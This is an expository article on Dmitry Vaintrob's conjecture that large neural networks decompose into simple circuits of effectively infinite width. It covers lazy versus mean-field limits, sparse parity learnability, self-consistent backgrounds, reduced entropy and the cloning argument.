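# Whether large neural networks decompose into small, simple circuits of effectively infinite width

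## The conjecture and the ideas it is built from

The neural networks behind modern AI systems are produced by a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on examples. Training doesn't explain what the finished numbers do. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internals. Many researchers hope that a large network is a collection of small mechanisms that people can understand one at a time.

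In mid-2026 Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on the theory of learning at the AI safety organisation Principles of Intelligence, gave that hope a mathematical form. He conjectured that a large neural network decomposes into small circuits, each simple enough that the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, is effectively infinite for it. The circuits constrain one another through shared resources and hierarchy, and are otherwise independent. Vaintrob calls this picture a cartoon and does not expect it to be the full story, partly because some circuits appear to depend on single neurons, where reasoning based on large numbers of neurons no longer applies.

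### Neurons, width and training

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Neurons stand in layers, and in the simplest design, the fully connected network, every neuron takes its inputs from all the neurons of the layer before. Neuron $i$ then outputs

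$$z_i = \varphi\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big),$$

where the $x_j$ are the outputs of the previous layer, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_i$ is the constant and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function, or activation function. The layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. Their width, written $N$, is something an engineer can change without touching the task: a network with a hundred neurons per hidden layer and one with a hundred thousand can both learn to sort the same photographs. So it makes sense to ask what happens to a network's solution as $N$ grows.

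Training usually means gradient descent. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The procedure works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the helpful direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises

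$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum w^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is weight regularization. A large weight survives it only if it improves accuracy by enough to cover its cost.

Gradient descent is hard to analyse, because the result depends on the whole path that the weights took. Theorists therefore often study the Bayesian posterior in its place. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over networks in which every weight is an independent random draw from a bell curve. They then reweight each possible network by how well it fits the data:

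$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; e^{-\beta L(\theta)}\,p_0(\theta),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior and $\beta$ sets how heavily accuracy counts. If the bell curve has variance $\sigma^2$, the negative logarithm of the right-hand side is $\beta L(\theta) + \sum w^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. These are the same two terms that regularized training minimises, and a narrower prior acts as a stronger penalty. The difference is that gradient descent delivers one network while the posterior is a whole distribution, with no training path to follow. A function that very many weight settings compute gets a large share of the probability for that reason alone.

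Bayesian learning is an imperfect stand-in for gradient-based training. Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan say in *Mean field sequence* (2026) that experiments with Bayesian learning frequently turn up structures similar to those that gradient methods find. On some tasks, though, the two give completely different results. One example came up in the discussion under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* (2026), the slides of a talk by Vaintrob's collaborator Kaarel Hänni. A reader asked whether a network of moderate size could learn to tell if the number of ones among 1,000 input bits is odd, which a circuit of about 2,000 logic gates can compute. Hänni answered yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. Vaintrob added that gradient methods do succeed in practice on an easier version, in which the network must also output the partial results for pairs of bits, groups of four and so on up. The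 posterior can find a solution that no sequence of small improvements leads to, so a theorem about Bayesian learning carries over to ordinary training only where such a sequence exists.

### What a circuit is

The word "circuit" entered interpretability through work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of its neurons, and a circuit as a set of features with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they traced how curve detectors use simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and how a car detector uses detectors for wheels and windows. To test their explanation of the curve circuit, they set all its weights by hand to match that explanation, and the handmade circuit behaved much like the original. This is good evidence that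 a person can write down an explanation of at least some parts of a trained network.

Language models also contain circuits. A well-known example, the induction circuit, continues repeated patterns of any words, even if the pattern never occurred in the training data. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again a page later, the circuit raises the model's probability for "Lovelace" as the next word. The circuit consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. The first, in an early layer, attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The second, in a later layer, is called the induction head. It finds a position whose record matches the current word, "Ada", and copies the word at that position, "Lovelace".

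A circuit in Vaintrob's conjecture is a part of the network's computation that carries out one identifiable task. It may spread over many neurons, and other circuits may use the same ones. Olah and colleagues had already found that circuits do not always have separate sets of neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, so nobody can tell its purpose from its value. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, which *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

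### Why anyone would assume infinite width

A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules. No one could follow them one by one, but a few quantities such as pressure and temperature describe the air extremely well because there are so many molecules. Random deviations in an average over $N$ independent parts shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so they are negligible for a litre of air but would make a dozen molecules harder to summarise.

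Vaintrob and Greenspan treat neurons somewhat like particles in a gas. In a very wide layer, removing one neuron barely changes what the network computes, so each neuron in effect adapts to a fixed background that the others create. That background is itself the sum of the neurons. They compare this to a neighbourhood bakery, which depends on the economy. Its closure would barely affect the economy, although the economy consists of businesses like it. In the equations, the background determines the statistics of a typical neuron, and those statistics must add up to the same background. Solving for a background that meets this condition is often enough to determine the whole system. The theorist then works with the probability distribution of one typical neuron instead of a list of all the neurons.

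Vaintrob argues that neurons are independent only once the background is given, and that the background can have a great deal of structure. This is his reply to the common objection that neurons which respond only to an average cannot cooperate, as real algorithms require. He explains this by saying that neurons have jobs. In a network that has learned a logic circuit, each gate would correspond to a job held by a large number of interchangeable neurons. A neuron with a given job takes its inputs from neurons whose jobs supply them, and it does not matter which individual neurons those are. The number of jobs can stay finite while the number of neurons goes to infinity, so an explanation in terms of jobs does not grow with the network.

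The width can go to infinity in more than one way. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* describes one version, in which the hidden layers stay static during training and the network learns no internal representation of its data. Vaintrob is most interested in a version where the hidden layers do learn.

No real network is infinitely wide. According to *PIRAMID progress and plans* (2026), the vectors that language models pass from layer to layer in practice have between 1,024 and 4,096 entries. At the upper end, the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rule gives deviations of about 1.6 per cent, which is small but far larger than in a gas. Vaintrob and Greenspan defend the idealisation on other grounds. They argue that claiming to have interpreted a mechanism always means claiming that a simplified model we understand accounts well for the real network's behaviour. If so, interpretability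 needs a stock of simplified models, and infinite width is one way of producing them. Experiments must still test whether a given model fits a given network.

### Who works on this

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, opened an internal research division in July 2026 to apply statistical physics to interpretability. *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) describes the division's three teams. Vaintrob leads the team on learning theory, Andrew Mack leads the team on interpretability tools, and Ari Brill leads the team building synthetic datasets with known hidden structure for testing theories and tools. The division's funders include the UK AI Security Institute. Its long-term goal is "ambitious" interpretability, the full reverse engineering of an AI system. It regards this as neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but as a useful proxy for the transparency that safety would require.

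Greenspan wrote the organisation's earlier roadmap on renormalization, the physicists' method for working out which details of a system still matter at larger scales. She developed it with Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, and Vaintrob links the conjecture to that programme. Vaintrob and Hänni co-authored the theorem from which the conjecture grew.

The other main centre is Zohar Ringel's group in Jerusalem, which approaches the subject from physics. Ringel worked out part of the theory in Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), a study of networks that learn to remove noise from sparse signals. Earlier, he worked with Noa Rubin and Inbar Seroussi on a statistical account of what every neuron does in a network that has learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Vaintrob and Greenspan regard this account as the approach's main success.

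Later in 2026 Vaintrob reported that he and his collaborators were posting many papers, written with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, on how Bayesian neural networks generalise. He interprets them as showing that, for various reasonable priors on the weights, Bayesian learning favours functions that small circuits can compute.

### The four claims

The conjecture joins four claims:

1. The computation of a large trained network decomposes into circuits.
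2. Each circuit has low complexity, on a measure that does not depend on the width of the network around it.
3. For each circuit, the network's actual width is effectively infinite.
4. Circuits affect one another only through shared resources and through hierarchy.

The conjecture's three claims can fail separately. A network could decompose into simple circuits that each ran on one dedicated neuron, in which case the circuits would not be effectively infinitely wide, because there would not be many neurons to average over. A network could also split neatly into parts, some of which were very complicated.

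The claim about complexity has the strongest mathematical support. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) studied infinitely wide Bayesian networks whose hidden layers learn. They proved that, at any fixed depth, such a network can learn a function from a moderate amount of data exactly when some network of moderate size can compute it, where "moderate" means bounded by a polynomial in the number of inputs. Infinite width therefore adds no spurious power, and a task that is simple for a small network stays simple however wide the network becomes. But the theorem covers only a whole, fully connected network learning a single function. It does not cover a circuit that shares its network with thousands of others, or the attention that induction heads rely on. Vaintrob hopes to explain induction heads, among other mechanisms, in this way,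 but the proof does not extend to them. He and Hänni also do not claim that practical training algorithms find the posterior.

The claim that circuits have effectively infinite width depends on the claim that they are simple. Vaintrob and Greenspan note that the infinite-width description is guaranteed to hold only when the width is gigantic compared with the amount of training data, a condition that no real model meets. A simple circuit might still meet it, because the width would only have to be large enough relative to the data needed to learn that circuit's task. Continuing a repeated pattern, for example, might need only a small amount.

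The conjecture would also fail if circuits interfered with one another in arbitrary ways, so the fourth claim limits their interactions to hierarchy and shared resources. Hierarchy means that one circuit works on the output of another, as the car detector does with the wheel detector. The standard example of a shared resource is the total size of the weights. Regularization constrains this total across all the circuits, so each is under more pressure to keep its weights small than it would be alone. Vaintrob deliberately leaves the general notion of a shared resource vague. This makes the fourth claim the hardest of the four to refute as it stands, since any unexpected influence between two circuits could be counted as another shared resource.

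## Two infinite-width limits and why they differ

An infinitely wide network's hidden layers stay fixed during training in the lazy limit and learn in the mean-field limit. For a network with one hidden layer, this difference comes from the factor in front of the sum over hidden units.

### The readout factor

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons. Theorists call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. Neuron $i$ computes $\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$ from the input $x$, where $w_i$ is its list of input weights. The network multiplies the result by a readout weight $a_i$ and adds up the neurons:

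$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\ \ \text{(lazy)},\qquad f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x)\ \ \text{(mean-field)}.$$

Under the prior, every $a_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The $N$ terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt N$. With the factor $1/\sqrt N$, a random network therefore has outputs of order 1. With $1/N$, its outputs shrink towards zero as the network widens, and it can output 1 only if the terms stop cancelling.

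Suppose training must change the output by 1 and every readout weight shifts in the direction that helps. In the lazy case, a shift of about $1/\sqrt N$ per neuron is enough, since $N$ such shifts, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt N$, add up to 1. With 10,000 neurons, that shift is a hundredth of the weight's random spread, too small to notice in a single neuron. In the mean-field case, each weight has to shift by about 1, which is as large as its random spread.

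Changing the scaling factor is equivalent to changing the strength of regularization. Keeping $1/\sqrt N$ but making the penalty on large readout weights $N$ times as strong also gives the mean-field network. Vaintrob and Greenspan attribute the weakness of the lazy limit to this choice of scaling, not to infinite width itself.

Moving a weight by $s$ times its spread lowers its log-probability under the prior by about $s^2/2$. Over the whole network, the total reduction is about 1 in the lazy case and about $N$ in the mean-field case, where the shifts are larger. If accuracy counted the same at every width, the prior would overwhelm the data in a wide mean-field network and the output would stay near zero. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore make accuracy count more as the width grows, using a posterior proportional to $e^{-N\bar\beta L}p_0$, with $\bar\beta$ independent of $N$.

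### Why hidden neurons freeze or move

So far only the readout weights have moved. To see what happens to a neuron's input weights $w$, single out one neuron and hold the rest of the network fixed. For each training input $x_\mu$, let $t_\mu$ be the gain in log-probability per unit increase in the network's output there. It is positive where the output is too low and negative where it is too high. In the lazy network, our neuron adds $a\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)/\sqrt N$ to the output, so the data multiply its prior probability by about

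$$\exp\Big(\frac{a}{\sqrt N}\sum_\mu t_\mu\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big).$$

Averaging over the possible values of $a$ leaves a factor for the input weights alone:

$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{2N}\Big[\sum_\mu t_\mu\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big]^2\Big).$$

As $N$ grows, the exponent goes to zero and the factor goes to 1, so the input weights keep their prior distribution. *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language* (Ringel, 2025) reaches the same conclusion using field theory. The data influence each neuron less as the network widens, although the neurons together still fit the data.

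In the mean-field network the neuron's contribution carries the smaller factor $1/N$, but accuracy counts $N$ times as much, so $t_\mu = N\tau_\mu$ for some $\tau_\mu$ that does not grow with the width. The two factors of $N$ cancel, and the input weights get the factor

$$\exp\Big(\frac12\Big[\sum_\mu \tau_\mu\,\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big]^2\Big).$$

A neuron whose responses line up with the network's remaining errors becomes more probable, however wide the network is.

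The frozen hidden layer turns the lazy network into a kernel method. Such a method predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with every training input, using a similarity function called the kernel. Here the kernel is

$$K_0(x,x')=\mathbb E_{w\sim p_0}\big[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(w\cdot x')\big],$$

the average product of a random neuron's responses to the two inputs. Anyone can compute it before seeing a single label. Training only decides how much each training example counts.

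### The exponent γ

Vaintrob and Hänni label the possible scalings with an exponent $\gamma$. The mean-field limit is $\gamma=1$. Every $\gamma<1$ gives a kernel method at infinite width, and they call $\gamma>1$ "over-rich". In the two-layer network, a readout factor of $N^{-(1+\gamma)/2}$ produces these scalings, with $\gamma=0$ giving $1/\sqrt N$ and $\gamma=1$ giving $1/N$. For the network to output 1, each readout weight has to shift by about $N^{(\gamma-1)/2}$, so the squared shift per neuron is about $N^{\gamma-1}$.

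Below $\gamma=1$, the weight penalty vanishes as the network widens, and the neurons freeze. Above it, the penalty outgrows the neurons' ordinary entropy, which favours solutions that many weight settings can realise. Learning then comes close to a search for the smallest weights that fit the data. At $\gamma=1$, the penalty and the entropy are the same size and both matter, which makes this the hardest case to analyse. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* concludes that Bayesian learning favours functions with small circuits. Hänni limits this conclusion to certain scalings of the prior.

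The boundary at $\gamma=1$ is sharp only at infinite width. With 10,000 neurons and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula gives a shift of about 0.63 per readout weight, much closer to the mean-field value of 1 than to the 0.01 at $\gamma=0$. The hidden neurons of a real network can therefore move a great deal even when $\gamma$ is below 1, on the lazy side of the boundary.

Even at $\gamma=1$, most of the hidden layer's possible behaviour stays random. Vaintrob and Hänni split a layer's responses into directions, which are patterns of response across all the inputs, and rank them by how strongly the layer expresses them. The strongest directions can become active, meaning they carry information from the data, while the rest remain lazy. Because each neuron's output is at most 1 in size, the strengths add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 directions can have a strength of 0.01 or above. At $\gamma>1$,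 the lazy directions become too weak to matter.

### What the lazy limit costs

Take 100 input bits, each written as $+1$ or $-1$, choose four of them, and let the right answer be the product of the four. This is a sparse parity function. The other 96 bits are irrelevant, but the learner does not know which ones they are. The number of possible choices is

$$\binom{100}{4}=3{,}921{,}225.$$

A learner that could check every choice against the data would need only about 30 random examples. Each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong choices, and $2^{30}$ is over a billion.

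A lazy network needs far more, because its prior treats all the input bits alike. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) deals with kernels that have this kind of symmetry, including those of fully connected lazy networks. Any function of $d$ bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, of which there are $2^d$, and a symmetric kernel learns all products of the same number of bits equally well. The learnability of a product is the fraction of it that the kernel method recovers on average, from 0 to 1. The paper's conservation law limits the total learnability of all the products to the number of training examples, $n$. The 3,921,225 products of four bits share whatever they get equally, so each has a learnability of at most

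$$\frac{n}{3{,}921{,}225}.$$

With a million examples, the kernel would recover about a quarter of the function at best, and it would need more than 3.5 million to recover 90 per cent. In effect, it searches all the products of four bits at once, with the data divided equally among them.

The paper shows that the learnability of the parity of all $d$ bits is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. With 100 bits, the denominator is about $6\times10^{29}$. Only one product contains every bit, so there are no other products of the same size to share learnability with it. The paper relies instead on an earlier result by Yang and Salman about the order in which such kernels learn products of different sizes. The kernels learn at least half of all the products no later than the full parity.

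A designer who knew the right four bits could build a less symmetric kernel that did better, but the kernel has to be fixed before the labels arrive. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the best approximation to a parity from any fixed set of features is its projection onto the space they span. On random inputs the four-bit products are mutually orthogonal, so their squared projections onto a space with 1,000 dimensions add up to at most 1,000. Spread over 3,921,225 products, that is less than 0.03 per cent each on average.

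Networks that learn their features can escape this limit. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities under certain input distributions where linear methods with fixed features cannot learn them efficiently. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) measures the gap with an error scaled so that always answering zero scores 1 and a perfect answer scores 0. Any kernel method with polynomial dimension and norm has an error of at least 1/3, while the network's error shrinks as the number of bits grows.

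The lazy limit learns four-bit parity from a polynomial amount of data, because the number of four-bit products grows only like $d^4/24$. The data it needs grows faster than any polynomial in $d$ only if the number of relevant bits grows too. For ten bits out of 100, there are already about 17 trillion products.

Gradient descent also struggles with parity when the inputs are uniformly random. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), it needs at least $d^{\Omega(k)}$ computational steps to learn a parity of $k$ bits at a constant noise level, whatever the architecture, where the exponent $\Omega(k)$ grows at least in proportion to $k$. In *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023), the width a network needs depends on $k$ but not on $d$, while a kernel method needs $d^{\Omega(k)}$ dimensions. But in the same analysis, the network needs on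 the order of $d^k$ training examples. On uniform inputs, then, these results show that the trained network can be smaller, but not that it needs less data. The parity count is strong evidence that the lazy limit is the wrong model for Bayesian learning of small circuits, but weaker evidence about gradient training.

Gradient training has an easier time when part of the answer points towards the rest. Ringel gives the example

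$$y(x)=w_*\cdot x+\epsilon\,(w_*\cdot x)^3,$$

where $w_*$ is an unknown direction among $d$ dimensions. The lazy network learns the linear and the cubic part separately. It needs about $d^3$ examples for the cubic part, because its symmetric prior gives equal probability to about $d^3$ cubic terms. With 50 dimensions that is of the order of 125,000 examples. A network with hidden neurons that move can find $w_*$ from the linear part and turn its neurons in that direction. What remains is a cubic function of one number, which should not be hard to learn. Ringel offers this half of the comparison as an intuition.

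Vaintrob and Greenspan still consider the lazy limit a useful baseline. They say that it is good enough to learn MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that its mathematics is much easier.

### Solving for the background

In the mean-field limit no one can write down the kernel in advance. The pull on each neuron depends on the network's errors, the errors depend on its output, and the output is an average over the neurons. A theorist has to solve for all of these together. For a two-layer network the calculation goes as follows:

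1. Guess the background, which here is the network's output $f(x_\mu)$ on each training input.
2. Work out the errors and the resulting pulls $\tau_\mu$, which are proportional to $y_\mu-f(x_\mu)$.
3. Reweight the prior for a single neuron, $p(a,w)\propto p_0(a,w)\exp\big(a\sum_\mu\tau_\mu\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)\big)$.
4. Average $a\,\varphi(w\cdot x)$ over this distribution. If the result is the $f$ from the first step, the guess was right.

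The smallest example has one training input, equal to 1, whose correct output is also 1, and no nonlinear function. Each neuron has two weights, $a$ and $w$, and contributes their product. Both weights have variance 1 under the prior. The pull is $\tau=1.5\,(1-f)$. The reweighted distribution is proportional to $\exp(-a^2/2-w^2/2+\tau aw)$, a two-dimensional bell curve. The correlation between $a$ and $w$ is $\tau$, the variance of each is $1/(1-\tau^2)$, and their average product is $\tau/(1-\tau^2)$.

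The only self-consistent background is the one where the network outputs 2/3, because the pull is then 0.5 and the neurons produce exactly 2/3 on average. A guess of 0.5 gives a pull of 0.75 and an average of about 1.71, which is too high. A guess of 0.8 gives a pull of 0.3 and an average of about 0.33, which is too low. At the solution, the variance of the input weights has risen from 1 to 4/3, so the hidden layer has learned something. In the lazy limit, the same rule for the pull gives an output of 0.6 and leaves the variance at 1.

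The general solution shows how closely the two limits are related. For fixed input weights $w$, the average of $a$ under the reweighted distribution is $\sum_\mu\tau_\mu\varphi(w\cdot x_\mu)$. Putting this into the fourth step gives

$$f(x)=\sum_\mu \tau_\mu\,K(x,x_\mu),\qquad K(x,x')=\mathbb E_{w\sim p}\big[\varphi(w\cdot x)\,\varphi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The lazy limit satisfies an equation of the same form, with the prior $p_0$ in place of the learned distribution $p$, so a two-layer mean-field network is a kernel method with a learned kernel.

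Deeper networks need such a distribution for every hidden layer, and each layer's distribution depends on the layers on both sides. Vaintrob and Hänni also allow for more than one self-consistent solution and call each one a "vacuum", a term from physics. An infinitely wide network is in one of the vacua that best balance accuracy against the penalty from the prior, and the posterior is a mixture of these vacua.

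The most doubtful step is the third, which assumes that the background alone determines the statistics of each part. This assumption fails for the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets in which each magnet depends directly on the states of its few nearest neighbours. An average over the whole grid misses this dependence. Vaintrob and Greenspan expect the assumption to hold better for neural networks because they are so highly connected. In a fully connected layer, all the neurons contribute to the same sums.

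### Training neurons one at a time

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested this on a small two-layer network with two input variables, a bounded activation function and unlimited training data. Each hidden neuron had two input weights, so they could plot it as a point in the plane and the whole layer as a cloud of points. After ordinary training, the cloud was shaped like a clover leaf. A lazy network's cloud would have remained a Gaussian blob.

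Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze the trained network and used it as a background for 2,048 new neurons. They trained each new neuron from random weights, independently of the others, on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. When they plotted all 2,048 together, the clover leaf reappeared. The new neurons, combined into a network, also had a loss very similar to the original's.

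The small example above suggests why the new neurons still learn even though the frozen network could already do the task. There, the background stops at 2/3 because the prior favours small weights, and the leftover error of 1/3 keeps each neuron's weights away from their random starting distribution. A new neuron trained on the same leftover error is pulled the same way, so it should end up with the same distribution.

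As a control, Vaintrob and Greenspan used the wrong background, taken from a model closer to the lazy limit. The new neurons did not line up with that background's cloud. Training neurons separately therefore does not reproduce every background, but it did reproduce the one that the neurons had produced by training together, as self-consistency requires.

The evidence is mainly pictures, and the setting is about as favourable as it could be. The network has only two inputs, so 2,048 points are plenty to fill out the cloud, and it has one hidden layer, so there is only one distribution to reproduce. An equally direct test on a deep network would have to reproduce several layers that depend on one another.

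### How independent neurons can cooperate

The experiment is also evidence against the objection that independent neurons cannot cooperate. The 2,048 neurons never interacted and were coordinated only by the background they shared, but together they did the same job as a network trained as a whole.

The neurons are conditionally independent given the background. Suppose that the right answer in the one-input example is either 1 or $-1$, and that an observer does not know which. About two thirds of the neurons have an $a$ and a $w$ with the same sign if the answer is 1, and with opposite signs if it is $-1$. The observer can inspect some of the neurons, work out the answer, and make better guesses about the rest, so the neurons are far from independent. An observer who already knows the background learns nothing about one neuron by looking at another. Vaintrob and Hänni state the general result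 that, within a given vacuum, any fixed number of neurons from a layer behave like independent draws from that layer's distribution once the network is wide enough. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos.

This kind of independence leaves room for algorithms. Take the four-bit parity again, but write the bits as 0 and 1, so that the question is whether an odd number of the four are 1. A circuit with six gates in two hidden layers can answer it:

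| Hidden layer | Gate | What it reads | When it outputs 1 (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | bits 1 and 2 | at least one is 1 |
| 1 | B | bits 1 and 2 | both are 1 |
| 1 | C | bits 3 and 4 | at least one is 1 |
| 1 | D | bits 3 and 4 | both are 1 |
| 2 | E | A − B + C − D | the total is at least 1 |
| 2 | F | A − B + C − D | the total is 2 |

A − B is 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1, and C − D does the same for the other two. Their sum is therefore 0, 1 or 2, and the final answer, E − F, is 1 only when the sum is 1.

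In a wide network each gate becomes a job, in Vaintrob's sense. With 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, 250 could have each of the jobs A to D, and 500 could have each of E and F. A neuron with job E takes as input the average of all the A neurons, minus the average of all the B neurons, and so on. The million weights between the two hidden layers come in only eight kinds, one for each pair of jobs. If one A neuron fails, the average over the A neurons changes by at most 0.4 per cent, which is harmless because an E neuron only has to distinguish a total of 0 from a total of 1.

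The second layer's background is the four averages for A, B, C and D. Given these averages, the E neurons are independent of one another. But they depend completely on how the first layer's neurons divide the work, so the network as a whole carries out a two-step algorithm.

The neurons in a lazy network cannot specialise in this way. Hidden neurons keep their random input weights, which are spread over all 100 bits, so no large group of them depends only on bits 1 and 2. The readout must build the parity from random mixtures of every bit, so the lazy limit needs millions of examples to learn a function that six gates can compute.

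A list of jobs simplifies the theory, in which Vaintrob and Hänni assign each layer a continuous probability distribution over the functions a neuron might compute. A short list of clean gates is the special case where this distribution concentrates around a few functions. A trained mean-field network may well compute four-bit parity with a messier mixture. Neither case covers specialisation, where only one neuron does a given job.

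## How a task can be simple at every width

The conjecture requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on the width of the network around a circuit. Vaintrob and Hänni use the prior, meaning the probability that a network with random weights computes the target function, and consider how fast that probability falls as the network widens. Parameter count is unsuitable because a wide network has many parameters even when it computes something trivial.

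### Reduced entropy

A target $y$ assigns a number between $-1$ and 1 to every string of $d$ bits. A network's error $L$ is its mean squared difference from the target over all $2^d$ strings. In the mean-field scaling, the probability that a random network of width $N$ has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The reduced entropy is the rate of this decline:

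$$s_\infty(y,\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\Big(-\frac1N\log \pi_N^0(L\le\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\pi_N^0$ stands for probability under the prior. The $\limsup$ is a precaution for cases where the ratio never settles on a single value. In words, reduced entropy is the cost per neuron, in log-probability, of computing the target to the given accuracy. If it is 3, a fraction of roughly $e^{-3N}$ of random networks are accurate enough. Doubling the width squares this tiny fraction, but the 3 stays the same. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

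The one-input example from the previous section is small enough to work out by hand. The input and the correct output are both 1, and each neuron contributes the product $aw$ of two random weights. A squared error of at most 1/9 means an output between 2/3 and 4/3. The least improbable way for the average product to reach 2/3 is for the neurons to follow the reweighted distribution with a pull of $\tau=0.5$, the same one that solved the example before. The standard formula for such rare averages gives

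$$s_\infty=\tau\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\log(1-\tau^2)\approx 0.333-0.144=0.19.$$

The main factor in the probability is therefore $e^{-0.19N}$, which is about $10^{-8}$ for 100 neurons and $10^{-82}$ for 1,000. Lowering the permitted error to 0.01 raises the reduced entropy to 0.32. In the lazy scaling, a random network's output has a spread of 1 at any width, so about 16 per cent of very wide networks have outputs between 2/3 and 4/3. The reduced entropy is then zero. Reduced entropy is informative in the mean-field scaling because every neuron has to change.

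Every function of $d$ bits has finite reduced entropy, because a wide enough network can store the complete table of answers. But for an arbitrary function, the guaranteed bound is polynomial in $2^d$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 bits. A target counts as simple if its reduced entropy grows only polynomially in $d$.

### The theorem

Vaintrob and Hänni consider a family of targets, one for each number of bits $d$, and networks of a fixed depth. They prove that four conditions are equivalent:

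1. An infinitely wide mean-field Bayesian network learns the target from a number of random examples that is polynomial in $d$.
2. A Bayesian network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it.
4. Its reduced entropy is polynomial in $d$.

To learn or compute a target here means to bring the error over all inputs towards zero as $d$ grows.

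The third condition requires only that a suitable small network exist, and the theorem then bounds how much data a Bayesian learner needs. For example, one hidden layer of 100 neurons can compute the parity of all 100 bits. Neuron $k$ outputs 1 if at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and the readout adds the neurons' outputs with alternating signs. If five bits are 1, the sum is $1-1+1-1+1=1$; if six are, it is 0. So a mean-field Bayesian network can learn full parity from polynomially many examples, while the lazy network needs a number that grows like $2^d$.

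The proof uses reduced entropy in both directions. Cloning turns a small network into a wide one, which proves that the target's reduced entropy is low. Conversely, when the reduced entropy is low, subsampling recovers a small network. Each step loses a little accuracy, so the precise theorem has slightly different error levels at the two ends, and the polynomials depend on the gap between them.

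### Cloning

Take a network whose hidden layers have two neurons each, with this matrix of weights between two of the layers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&-6\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the neurons of the earlier layer output 1 and 0.25, the neurons of the later layer receive $3\cdot1-6\cdot0.25=1.5$ and $3\cdot0.25=0.75$.

To make the network three times as wide, copy every neuron three times and divide the weights between hidden layers by three:

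$$W_{\text{cloned}}=\begin{pmatrix}
1&-2&1&-2&1&-2\\
0&1&0&1&0&1\\
1&-2&1&-2&1&-2\\
0&1&0&1&0&1\\
1&-2&1&-2&1&-2\\
0&1&0&1&0&1
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The earlier layer now outputs $(1,\,0.25,\,1,\,0.25,\,1,\,0.25)$. The first row gives $3\cdot(1-0.5)=1.5$ and the second gives $3\cdot0.25=0.75$, as before. Each clone therefore receives the same input as its original and produces the same output, and this holds in every later layer. Clones in the first layer keep their originals' input weights. Clones in the last hidden layer keep their originals' readout weights, because the mean-field output is an average, which doesn't change when every neuron is copied equally often.

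The sum of squared weights in the small matrix is $9+36+0+9=54$. The large matrix contains nine copies each of 1, $-2$, 0 and 1, so its sum of squares is $9\cdot(1+4+0+1)=54$. With $c$ copies of each neuron, every weight is $c$ times smaller but occurs $c^2$ times, so the sum of squares is the same for any $c$.

Vaintrob and Hänni write hidden layers with a factor of $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum, so the prior applies to weights $\sqrt N$ times larger than the ones above. Their squares add up to 108 in the small matrix and 324 in the large one. Under the prior, the loss in log-probability is half of this sum, or 27 nats per neuron at both widths. Cloning therefore leaves the loss per neuron, which reduced entropy measures, unchanged.

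This calculation isn't yet a proof, since a random network has zero probability of matching any list of weights exactly, so the weights need some margin. Most of them can stay random, which matters because if all $N$ weights coming into a neuron had to lie within a narrow margin, each neuron's contribution to the entropy would grow with the width, and the reduced entropy would be infinite. In the example, the three weights that connect a neuron to the three clones of the same original only have to add up to 3, because the clones all output the same number. The values 1, 1 and 1 work, and so do 5, $-2$ and 0. With a million clones of each original, a neuron's incoming weights would still have to match only one total per original.

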